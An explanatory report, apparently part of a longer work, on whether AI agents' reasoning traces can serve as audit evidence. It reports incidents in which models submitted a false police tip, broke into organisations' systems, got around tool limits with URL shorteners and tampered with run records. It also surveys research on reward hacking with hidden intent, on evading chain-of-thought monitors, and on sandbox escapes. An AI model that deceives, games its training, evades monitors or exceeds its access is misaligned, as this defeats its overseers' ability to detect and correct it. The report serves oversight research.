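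By that description, Comet is one of the more open products in the Index. But the entry lists Comet's underlying model as "unsure", so a reader cannot infer whether the visible reasoning is raw or summarised. The Index also did not test whether the trace is complete. The entry mentions criticism of a hidden interface in Comet that could run commands on the user's computer, outside the browser. A list of browser actions might not include such commands.

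The same entry has "None found" for internal safety evaluation results, third-party testing and a sandbox (a closed environment that limits the damage an agent can do). The Index uses "None found" when it found no public information, and "None" when it confirmed that nothing existed. Perplexity may have tested Comet privately, and it has published research on defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent carries them out as if the user had given them. Comet is one of 25 agents, out of the 30 in the Index, that disclose no internal safety results.

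A visible trace cannot replace a safety evaluation. A user watching Comet book a flight might notice in the sidebar that it skipped the fare rules, but only repeated runs on prepared pages would show how often it follows instructions hidden in them. Security researchers at Brave had to look for the flaw to find that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection.

Watching the agent is also of limited use when it acts quickly and without asking for approval. According to the entry, the user can pause or stop Comet at any time but has little opportunity to guide it while it works. In a prompt-injection attack, the sidebar might list the harmful step correctly, but only just after the agent had taken it.

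The websites that Comet visits receive much less information about its actions than its user does. According to Perplexity's documentation, requests appear to come from the user's home internet address, and third parties have reported that Comet identifies itself with the same label as Chrome. An airline investigating a disputed booking could not tell from that information whether the customer or the agent had made it. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon has threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent.

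### A false police tip and the logs behind it

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms.

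The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account. An investigator could therefore tell from the page and the submitted form, without any reasoning trace, that the tip was invented. It is harder to determine why the model invented it. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but has said this view may change. There may be little reasoning to consult, since Haiku 4.5 reasons only when someone turns the feature on and cannot reason between tool calls.

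Two organisations had a record of the tip, and neither noticed it for more than two months. The police website marked the submission as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The model had left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had no obvious reason to connect it with Anthropic. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic came across the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. ABC News gives the same date but doesn't mention where Anthropic found it.

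The police say that Anthropic told them on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police looked in the website's tip records and found the submission only after Anthropic told them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases from its tests and its staff's use of Claude. Models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names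 and some details, partly at the organisations' request.

Claude had used URL-shortening services, which replace a web address with a short link that forwards to it, to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages. If a log stored only the addresses Claude requested, someone reading it would see the short links and have to follow each one to learn where Claude had gone.

Anthropic had already found that summer that incidents in logs are easy to miss. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had logged the runs, but Fortune (2026) reported that it began the review only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

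That review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search passed over a set from runs that turned out to have had internet access. Staff found the set in August, about seven months after the incident, because they were assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organisation, to examine.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the police tip. The tip does not contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it far less serious than the break-ins. But the search could miss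 problems its designers had not anticipated. The tip came from a task that was meant to use live websites, so signs of internet access would not have distinguished it from thousands of harmless runs.

Anthropic has since tried to catch such actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that checks in real time whether a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, the program blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny recounts that after the October cases, Anthropic built further tools that blocked all of the actions in its report when it tested them. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring was reliable. The tests used cases Anthropic already knew about, so they do not show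 how well the tools would handle a kind of mistake that nobody has yet found in the logs.

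## What a reasoning trace can and cannot prove

An auditor who obtained the booking agent's raw trace would find a remark that "flexible" might cover only changes, not refunds, followed by the offer of a refundable fare. That would rule out the possibility that the agent never came across the difference between the two. It would not show why the agent made the offer anyway, because the real cause may not appear in the trace.

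### Explaining behaviour and predicting it

An unfaithful trace, one that misrepresents what produced the behaviour, can still be monitorable, meaning that a reader can use it to detect or predict the behaviour. Suppose the airline's search tool lists several flexible fares, and repeated trials show that the agent nearly always offers the first one. In its trace, the agent doesn't mention the order. It explains its choice by departure times, then writes that it will call the fare refundable without opening the rules. The explanation is wrong, since reversing the list would change the choice. But someone who read the trace before the message went out could predict that the agent was about to make an unchecked claim, and could stop the message.

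*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that a trace can be useful evidence for a monitor, the person or program that reads it, even when it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. Conversely, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research in which models appeared faithful but remained hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

A reader cannot tell from a single trace whether it is faithful. In the example, someone had to reorder the list and run the agent again to find out. Monitorability is easier to measure. Researchers collect runs whose outcomes they already know, give the traces to a monitor and count how often the monitor is right.

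### The hint experiment

The best-known test of faithfulness is in Anthropic's paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Chen, Benton and colleagues asked a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. Another put the answer in the question's metadata, and a third was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system, along with the answer supposedly found there.

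The researchers then selected the cases in which the hint appeared to have worked, meaning that the model chose some other answer without the hint and the hinted answer with it. For each case they checked whether the trace mentioned using the hint. If S is the number of switches to the hinted answer, and M is the number of those switches in which the trace mentions using the hint, the basic score is:

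**F = M / S**

Models also change their answers by chance, so some of the switches have nothing to do with the hint. Chen and colleagues estimated how many from the switches between two answers that the hint did not favour. Let n be the number of options, p the rate of switches to the hinted answer, and q the rate of switches from one unhinted answer to another. If chance switches fall evenly across the options, the share of switches that the hint really caused is:

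**α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) p)**

The final score is F divided by α, capped at 1. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions without a hint. When the hint is added, 200 answers change to the hinted option and 40 change to one of the other two. That is an average of 20 for each of the other options, so about 20 of the 200 changes would probably have happened without the hint, and α is 0.9. If 45 of the 200 traces mention the hint, F is 22.5% and the corrected score is 25%.

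Two of the six kinds of hint in the experiment involved misconduct. One was the unauthorised access hint, and the other let the model exploit the code grading its answers.

| Result | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score across all six kinds of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Score on the two hints involving misconduct | 20% | 29% |
| Average length of traces that mentioned the hint | 1,439 tokens | 4,737 tokens |
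| Average length of traces that left it out | 2,064 tokens | 6,003 tokens |

The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models also mentioned the hint less often on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the easier MMLU questions.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in six environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the models were rewarded for choosing it. The models learned to take the reward on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned the hint in their reasoning traces in fewer than 2% of cases. Someone checking those traces for signs that training had taught the model to cheat would have missed it almost every time.

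These scores apply only to cases where an outside nudge changed the answer and took almost no work to follow, so they do not mean that three-quarters of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces were false. Many of the questions an auditor might ask about a commercial product still concern such cases, such as whether a customer's name affected a loan decision or a sponsored listing affected a recommendation.

Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) repeated the basic design on a larger scale, with more than 9,000 test cases and 11 models. The models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, but they usually acknowledged having noticed them when Mehta asked directly. Telling the models that someone was watching made no difference. When instructed to report hints, the models did so, but they also reported hints that were not there, and their accuracy fell. Hints that appealed to the user's preferences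 were the ones the models followed most often and reported least.

The false reports matter for audits because they show that a trace can also include causes that had no effect. If a deployer instructed its agent to list every influence on each decision, the list would probably include some factors that didn't affect the decision.

How an influence reaches the model also affects whether a monitor can detect it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) delivered the same influence explicitly in some runs and implicitly in others. The implicit version still changed the model's behaviour, but the monitor's detection rate fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four settings and by 11 points in a third. Because the influence was the same, the drop is hard to attribute to a change of task.

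Even a trace that contains the evidence may need careful reading. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes two cases in which a model withheld something from the user. In one, the trace contained an admission that the model was hiding information and a plan for a cover story. In the other, the trace contained no admission, and the model described the omission as offering "a different perspective". A monitor searching for signs of deceit would probably catch the first and could easily miss the second.

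An incriminating passage in a trace is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the booking agent wrote that the fare might not be refundable, the travel company has good grounds to say that the doubt arose before the sale. If the trace doesn't mention any doubt, the company has learned little about what influenced the agent.

### Monitors that read reasoning and monitors that see only actions

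Traces have a better record of catching misconduct than of explaining it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They were training a reasoning model on programming tasks and rewarding it for code that passed a set of tests. The model found two general ways to cheat. It could make the program exit before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that caused the tests to be skipped.

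The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent it was checking. It caught 60% of the cheating when given only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when also given the reasoning. The cheating code could be hard to spot in a long file, but the reasoning often contained the plan in plain words.

OpenAI then used the monitor in training and penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model cheated less after a small amount of this training, but with more it learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning. It kept cheating at a significant rate, and the monitor caught little of it. An auditor who read the resulting model's traces would have found fewer signs of cheating than before and could have mistaken this for better behaviour. How reliable a model's traces are as evidence therefore depends on how the model was trained, which a customer cannot learn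 from the traces.

The 95% figure is recall, the share of bad runs that the monitor catches. A monitor could reach 100% recall by flagging every run, so a later OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025), used a score that also penalizes false alarms. This score, g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.72, and one that flags every run scores zero.

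The study's tests fall into three groups. In the first, the researchers add an outside influence, such as a hint about the answer or a suggestion in favour of an immoral judgment, and the monitor must identify it. In the second, the monitor must work out which steps the model took, such as which theorems it applied to a problem. In the third, the monitor must predict an outcome, such as whether the model will claim to have completed a task when it lacked the necessary information. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) later reused some of these tests.

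Guan and colleagues found most frontier models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability scores. They also found that a smaller model set to reason for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading traces as potentially "far more effective" than monitoring actions alone.

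Even when a monitor has good scores of this kind, its flag is not proof that a run was bad. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and that 10 of an agent's 10,000 runs are bad. It will flag nine or ten of the bad runs and about 100 good ones. Someone then has to check the tool calls and results behind each flag, and the travel company's action log may be more useful for that than the trace that triggered the flag.

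Reading the reasoning can also make a monitor worse at catching violations. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) examined models that, during reinforcement learning, increasingly argued for answers that broke a written set of principles. It tested whether small monitors, given the principles and the final answer, could catch these violations with and without the trace. Monitors missed some violations with the trace that they caught without it, and the number of these cases grew as training went on. A human reviewer who reads a fluent argument that "flexible" means refundable might make the same mistake, and could guard against it by judging the message to the customer before reading the trace.

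The reader was the weak point in that study, since the same answers had been enough to reveal the violations. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats this as part of a sequence of five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. It proposes a separate indicator for each condition, so that when several indicators worsen together, the problem can be traced to the earliest condition that failed. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm, and the threats listed for it include a weak monitor and a monitor that colludes with the model.

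### Tasks that need written reasoning

The poor results on hints and the good results on cheating look less contradictory when we consider how difficult the tasks are. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might reveal misconduct. The model needs the text as working memory on hard tasks, and on easier ones it may tend to write down its plans, though training can change that tendency.

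A model can follow a hint that names the answer without any intermediate steps. For *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore redesigned earlier experiments of this type, making the bad behaviour hard enough that the model had to work through several steps to carry it out. Those steps appeared in the trace, where a monitor could read them.

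Emmons and colleagues told models to evade a monitor that read their reasoning traces. The models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed human-written strategies or repeated attempts with feedback from the monitor. Emmons and colleagues concluded that monitoring traces is a worthwhile defence against severe harm that takes complicated planning. They did not extend this conclusion to auditing a model for bias, where the trace may be a justification the model composed for a choice it had effectively already made.

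METR reached a similar result in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It used hints like Anthropic's but varied how much work it took to extract the answer. The harder hints required a calculation that the model could not do without writing it out. When a model used one of these hints, its trace showed it doing so in all but a handful of cases. METR also built a detector to judge from the trace whether a model had used a hint. The detector caught about 99% of the cases in which the model had, with a false alarm rate well under 1%. It worked even when the model never openly acknowledged the hint, because the trace often contained other signs.

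The METR detector shows that a trace can be unfaithful and still informative. But METR knew what hints it had planted, so it could tell the detector what kind of influence to look for. An auditor of a commercial product would not have that advantage.

Very little of this helps with the Lisbon booking, because any current model can treat "flexible" as "refundable" in a single step, without writing out its reasoning. It can favour the first item on a list, or an applicant with a familiar name, in the same way. An agent is more likely to write out a long plan when its actions take many steps, such as breaking into a server or hiding a transfer of money. Access to raw traces is therefore most useful for investigating elaborate misconduct, and less useful in the ordinary disputes that customers and deployers are likely to have.

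### How much weaker the evidence became in 2026

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that reasoning traces were a fragile source of evidence. Heavier reinforcement learning could make traces drift from readable language, since the training rewards only the result. Developers could also make traces less reliable by penalising bad thoughts directly, as OpenAI had done in its experiment, or indirectly, by training a model's answers to look good and changing its reasoning as a side effect. New architectures might reason in internal numbers without needing text.

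Research since then has focused on whether models can solve hard problems without written reasoning and whether they can control what their written reasoning contains. Either ability would weaken a trace as evidence. Researchers call the second one controllability and usually test it by giving the model an instruction about its trace, such as to avoid a particular word.

Early results on controllability were encouraging. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that several frontier models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about how to reason. Larger models did somewhat better, but control fell quickly with longer reasoning or more post-training (the training after a model first learns to predict text). OpenAI took this to suggest that models might also be unable to hide their reasoning from monitors.

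This inability was fairly easy to reduce. In April, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) trained four reasoning models on as few as 240 examples of following instructions about their reasoning. Their average score on a different set of control tasks, with instructions the training had not covered, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, which is still low.

A model that has more control over its reasoning can reveal less in its trace, even when nobody asks it to hide anything. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with a version that was better at controlling its reasoning. Both models were given side tasks along with the main one. Without any instruction to conceal, the more controllable version was harder to monitor, apparently because it completed the side tasks without mentioning them. Shorter traces explained only part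 of the gap. When the more controllable version was told to hide its reasoning, its monitorability score (g-mean²) often fell almost to zero, while the original model remained comparatively easy to monitor.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship between them depended on the choice of control task and monitoring test. A controllability score alone therefore cannot show how monitorable a model is.

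*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026), an OpenAI study, examined what makes models better at reasoning without writing and at controlling their traces. It found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase control over the trace. The study describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

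This is less reassuring than OpenAI's finding in March that more post-training was associated with less control. The two findings need not conflict, since the effect may depend on what the training contains. But developers pursue lower perplexity anyway, because it makes models more capable in general, so a company could avoid penalising bad thoughts and still find that its next model needed to write down less of its reasoning.

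OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed how quickly reasoning traces can become less informative about a model's misbehaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, which says that in OpenAI's standard tests Astra's traces contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models. Forkast, a trade publication, reported that control over the trace rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra at matched lengths. When testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the misbehaviour, compared with nearly all of the previous model's.

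That last result describes what Astra can do when someone tells it to evade, which differs from what it does in ordinary use. OpenAI says it still monitors Astra's complete runs inside the company, including the chain of thought.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published similar findings on 2 December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site Ifeng gave the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

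The institute measured how much a model could do without written working by giving it mathematics problems, each rated by how long a strong competition student would need. Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested before got beyond about six. A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a broader set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a possible range from 8 minutes to an hour. It cites the institute's estimate as 30 minutes, so the exact number is uncertain. There is little doubt that the time has increased. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028, and even the lowest figure for Astra is above that.

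These results suggest that the difficulty at which a model has to write out its reasoning has risen since the experiments by Emmons and colleagues and METR. Those experiments worked because the models of 2025 could not do the harder tasks without writing. Astra might do a calculation that those models had to write out and leave no sign of it in its trace, so an auditor who wanted the same assurance would have to repeat the tests on Astra with harder tasks.

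The institute also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but according to Ifeng they still struggled to do it throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. A long trace from a long job is therefore still likely to be better evidence than a short one, provided that the auditor gets all of it. The tests used explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figure for how often models leave content out in normal use.

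In another test, the institute had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions, not their reasoning traces. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes came to about 16% of the total. The institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result means that action logs, like traces, are losing some of their value to outside auditors as a way to detect misconduct.

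A model's awareness of being watched also makes its traces harder to interpret. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. Clean traces from a test may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model writes for a travel company's customers.

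Traces have still been useful in actual incidents. Rein (2026), writing for METR in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that when models recently broke into other companies' systems, they left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs. OpenAI's agents have also tried to tamper with their own run records, according to Ifeng, but their reasoning in those cases was transparent, and METR found no sign that any agent had altered its reasoning record. Rein advises treating everything a model writes as untrusted input and protecting the systems that record it as carefully as any other critical security system.

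AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system, so each score applies only to one model and one monitor. The 95% score OpenAI measured in 2025 was for a model it has since replaced several times. A provider that wants to use traces as evidence about a current product needs a current measurement.

### What survives in a summary

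Nearly everything known about the value of traces comes from researchers who could read the raw text. Chen and colleagues tested their own company's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anyone who runs R1's published weights can read its traces. Baker and colleagues studied a model that OpenAI itself was training. Customers of the current commercial models receive at most a summary written by a separate model, and the scores for raw traces do not apply to that summary.

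The obvious test is to give the same monitor the same set of runs in three forms: actions only, actions with summaries, and actions with raw traces. Comparing the g-mean² scores would show how much of the advantage of reading reasoning remains when the monitor sees only a summary of it. Very few such comparisons, if any, have been published. Nobody outside the providers can currently say whether a monitor that reads summaries performs more like OpenAI's 95% or its 60%, or falls below both.

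*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary on programming problems. It also found that one summary of a mathematical trace kept only remarks about formatting the answer. One case does not establish how often this happens, but it shows that a customer can receive text that looks like an account of the reasoning and contains none of the reasoning that mattered.

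A summary probably loses some kinds of evidence more easily than others. An elaborate plan to get round a restriction would take up much of the trace, so even a mediocre summary should include it. A mention of a hint might take up half a sentence in a trace of two thousand tokens, and a summariser that keeps the main line of argument would tend to drop it, just as the invented summary of the Lisbon booking left out the remark about "flexible".

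Summaries also make the hint experiment unreliable. If 40 of 100 raw traces mentioned the hint and the summariser dropped ten of those mentions, a researcher who had only the summaries would report a score of 30%. For any one of the 70 summaries that did not mention the hint, the researcher could not tell whether the model or the summariser had left it out. A summariser that could see the question could also inflate the score by adding a reason that was not in the original trace.

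A monitor might even do worse with a summary than with no reasoning. The small monitors in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* did worse after reading a persuasive justification, and a summariser that cut the hesitations from a trace but kept its conclusions would make the justification more persuasive. No published result settles whether this happens in practice, but the possibility is a reason for a travel company to check summaries against the action log before relying on them.

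Researchers could begin to study what summaries of reasoning traces leave out by running an open-weight model on tasks with known outcomes, having a second model summarise the traces, and comparing the summaries with the originals. The result would depend heavily on the summariser and its instructions, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not let customers inspect theirs. Measuring what a commercial product's summaries leave out requires both the raw traces and the summaries from the same runs. For closed models, only the provider, or an auditor to whom the provider has given the raw traces, can have both.

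## Why companies hide reasoning

Providers give four main reasons for withholding raw traces. Rivals could use the traces to copy the model, public attention could make them less accurate records of the model's reasoning, they may contain dangerous or private material, and most users would rather have a quick, readable answer. Providers could publish traces for everyone, give a deployer the traces from its own account, or let an auditor read some in confidence. Most of the reasons are strong against publication but much weaker against confidential access. Providers also have a commercial interest in secrecy.

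### Distillation

In distillation, a model called the student learns to copy the original model by predicting its outputs token by token. The student learns little from an answer alone because the answer leaves out the steps that led to it. In OpenAI's example of a billed response, withholding the reasoning trace removes 86% of the text that a rival could train on.

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a small Llama model trained on full reasoning traces scored 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while the same model trained only on the answers scored 5.2%. On a harder set, the scores were 15.4% and 6.8%. A student model may not need many traces, since *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites two studies in which as few as 1,000 good ones sharply improved a student's performance in mathematics.

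Within eleven days in February 2026, the three large American providers all complained that others were copying their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's abilities in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning traces.

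In a memo to a US House committee the same day, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

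| Company accused | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, the grading of answers, and replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision; later, Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

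MiniMax, which accounts for nearly 80% of these exchanges, sought code and tool calls. Anthropic doesn't say that MiniMax also sought reasoning traces. A provider has to give customers code and tool calls for the product to work, so hiding traces would have done little to stop MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three. The smallest campaign did target reasoning, and it was still 150 times the size of the training sets that *NaturalThoughts* mentions.

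Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and other signs, but it did not publish those records. DeepSeek's researchers had already rebutted a similar accusation, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) recount in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*.

Some support has since come from the US government. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies, including the three in Anthropic's post. MeriTalk reported that the agencies found these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies have no AI products to protect, but their government does want to stay ahead of China in AI.

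Anthropic also argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raises the same concern and calls reasoning traces a prime target. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that, in an April 2026 memo, the White House accused foreign companies of deliberately stripping out security measures but conceded that their copies do not match the full abilities of American models. A weaker copy is less dangerous but could still help someone plan a cyber attack.

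Distillation was also the main reason Anthropic limited the reuse of thinking blocks in 2026. Anthropic says that illicit campaigns commonly alter the earlier turns of a conversation, and that it applied the limits to new accounts first because this abuse was most concentrated there. Tying blocks to the account that created them makes it harder for a distiller to continue from a new account after a ban.

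Honest developers bear some of the burden. They may need to rewrite software that condenses a long conversation or changes an agent's tools partway through. Customers who instead have the affected blocks removed may use many more tokens.

#### Whether hiding traces stops copying

Two studies from 2026 suggest that withholding reasoning traces gives less protection than the figures for answer-only training imply. In one, *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a small Llama model on reasoning reconstructed from the answers and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 52.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 16.4% for the same model trained on the answers and summaries alone. The reconstructions did not have to match OpenAI's hidden traces to be useful for training.

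Javaheri and colleagues compared reconstructed traces with real ones from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. In their tests with an open model, student models trained on the real traces did better at first, but the gap nearly disappeared after a further round of reinforcement learning. In the tests with the Claude and GPT models, the two kinds of student also ended up about equally good. A company serious about copying a rival would almost certainly do the reinforcement learning anyway.

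These experiments used student models of at most three billion parameters and covered only mathematics, so the result may not carry over to a large model that learns to run long agent tasks. If it does, hiding the raw traces gives little extra protection to a provider that shows summaries. That would weaken the case for hiding the traces, but a provider could also respond by withholding the summaries, which current defaults already leave out.

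Companies can resist copying without hiding the reasoning from honest customers. Javaheri and colleagues favour looking for patterns across many requests, since a single request from a distiller may look like anyone else's. They accept that this is hard in real time when the requests come from many accounts in different places.

Providers could also return a trace rewritten to be poor training material. In the trace-rewriting study, the Llama model that scored 57.7% when trained on ordinary traces scored 8.6% when trained on rewritten ones. This might be the worst option for an audit, because the customer would receive text that only looks like a raw trace. A provider that used the method would need to label the text clearly and keep the original.

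#### Who could copy a model from its traces

Distillation is a strong reason not to publish traces in bulk. It also counts against giving every paying customer raw traces by default, since the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation used customer accounts. Anthropic considers an attack successful if it yields roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and brings a real improvement in high-risk skills, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document. A travel company with 200 bookings a day would collect 10,000 transcripts in 50 days, even if it had no intention of training a model.

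However, the travel company needs only one trace, not 10,000, to settle the dispute over the Lisbon fare, and nobody can copy a model from a single trace. A provider that refuses to release it needs another reason, such as the work of checking each request or the risk that distillers would invent disputes to obtain traces.

An auditor might want several hundred traces, or several thousand to support a claim about rare faults. Several thousand traces are enough to be useful for training, so the provider would have to restrict their use by contract or have the auditor read them on its premises. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all gave METR raw traces in early 2026, around the time they were complaining about distillation, so they evidently thought the risk of the traces being used for training was manageable.

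### Keeping traces honest

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it argued that hiding the reasoning trace would help keep the model safe. It wanted to read the trace for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. For that to work, it said, the model must have "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form", so the company could not train the trace to comply with its policies or suit users' preferences. Without that training, a trace may contain things a company would not want its customers to read. OpenAI did not want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought", so it hid the trace.

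OpenAI's later experiment supports the part of its statement about training, since the model learned to leave out its plans when OpenAI penalised it for revealing them. But a company can display a trace without training the model on anyone's reaction to it. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't explain why showing the text would lead to altering it.

The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief advises developers, all else being equal, not to train reasoning traces to "look nice". It also declines to recommend disclosing traces to the public, on the grounds that disclosure would bring outside pressure to "sanitize" or "curate" them.

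For example, suppose the booking agent wrote in its trace that a customer seemed unlikely to read the fare rules. A screenshot of that remark would embarrass the travel company and the provider. Training the model not to write such remarks could quickly prevent further embarrassment, but the retrained agent might take advantage of inattentive customers just as often and leave no sign of it.

The brief gives no example of a developer that has done this. There should be evidence to look for, because DeepSeek has let the public read its models' reasoning since January 2025, and Anthropic did so for a few months with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A researcher could test whether traces became less useful to a monitor after a developer began showing them, although it would be hard to separate the effect of public pressure from that of other changes between models.

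If a company hides its models' traces, outsiders have to take its word that it hasn't trained the models to produce traces that look good. Hiding traces also doesn't remove other pressures on them, and the brief warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the access to a model's reasoning that traces provide. It recommends that developers publish standard tests of monitorability and report their models' results. Outsiders could then notice a decline in monitorability without reading any traces, if they trusted the company's testing.

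The argument about pressure applies mainly to publication. Deployers might add to the pressure if they passed raw traces on to the public, but their engineers would want the awkward remarks left in because they help find faults. The brief contains no objection to giving auditors confidential access under a non-disclosure agreement, which would bar them from posting screenshots.

Audits could still distort traces in another way: if a troubling passage could lead to an unfavourable verdict, a company would have a reason to train its model not to produce such passages. An auditor could reduce this incentive by asking how the company trained the model's reasoning and by not treating a trace without them as proof of good behaviour.

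### Dangerous and private content

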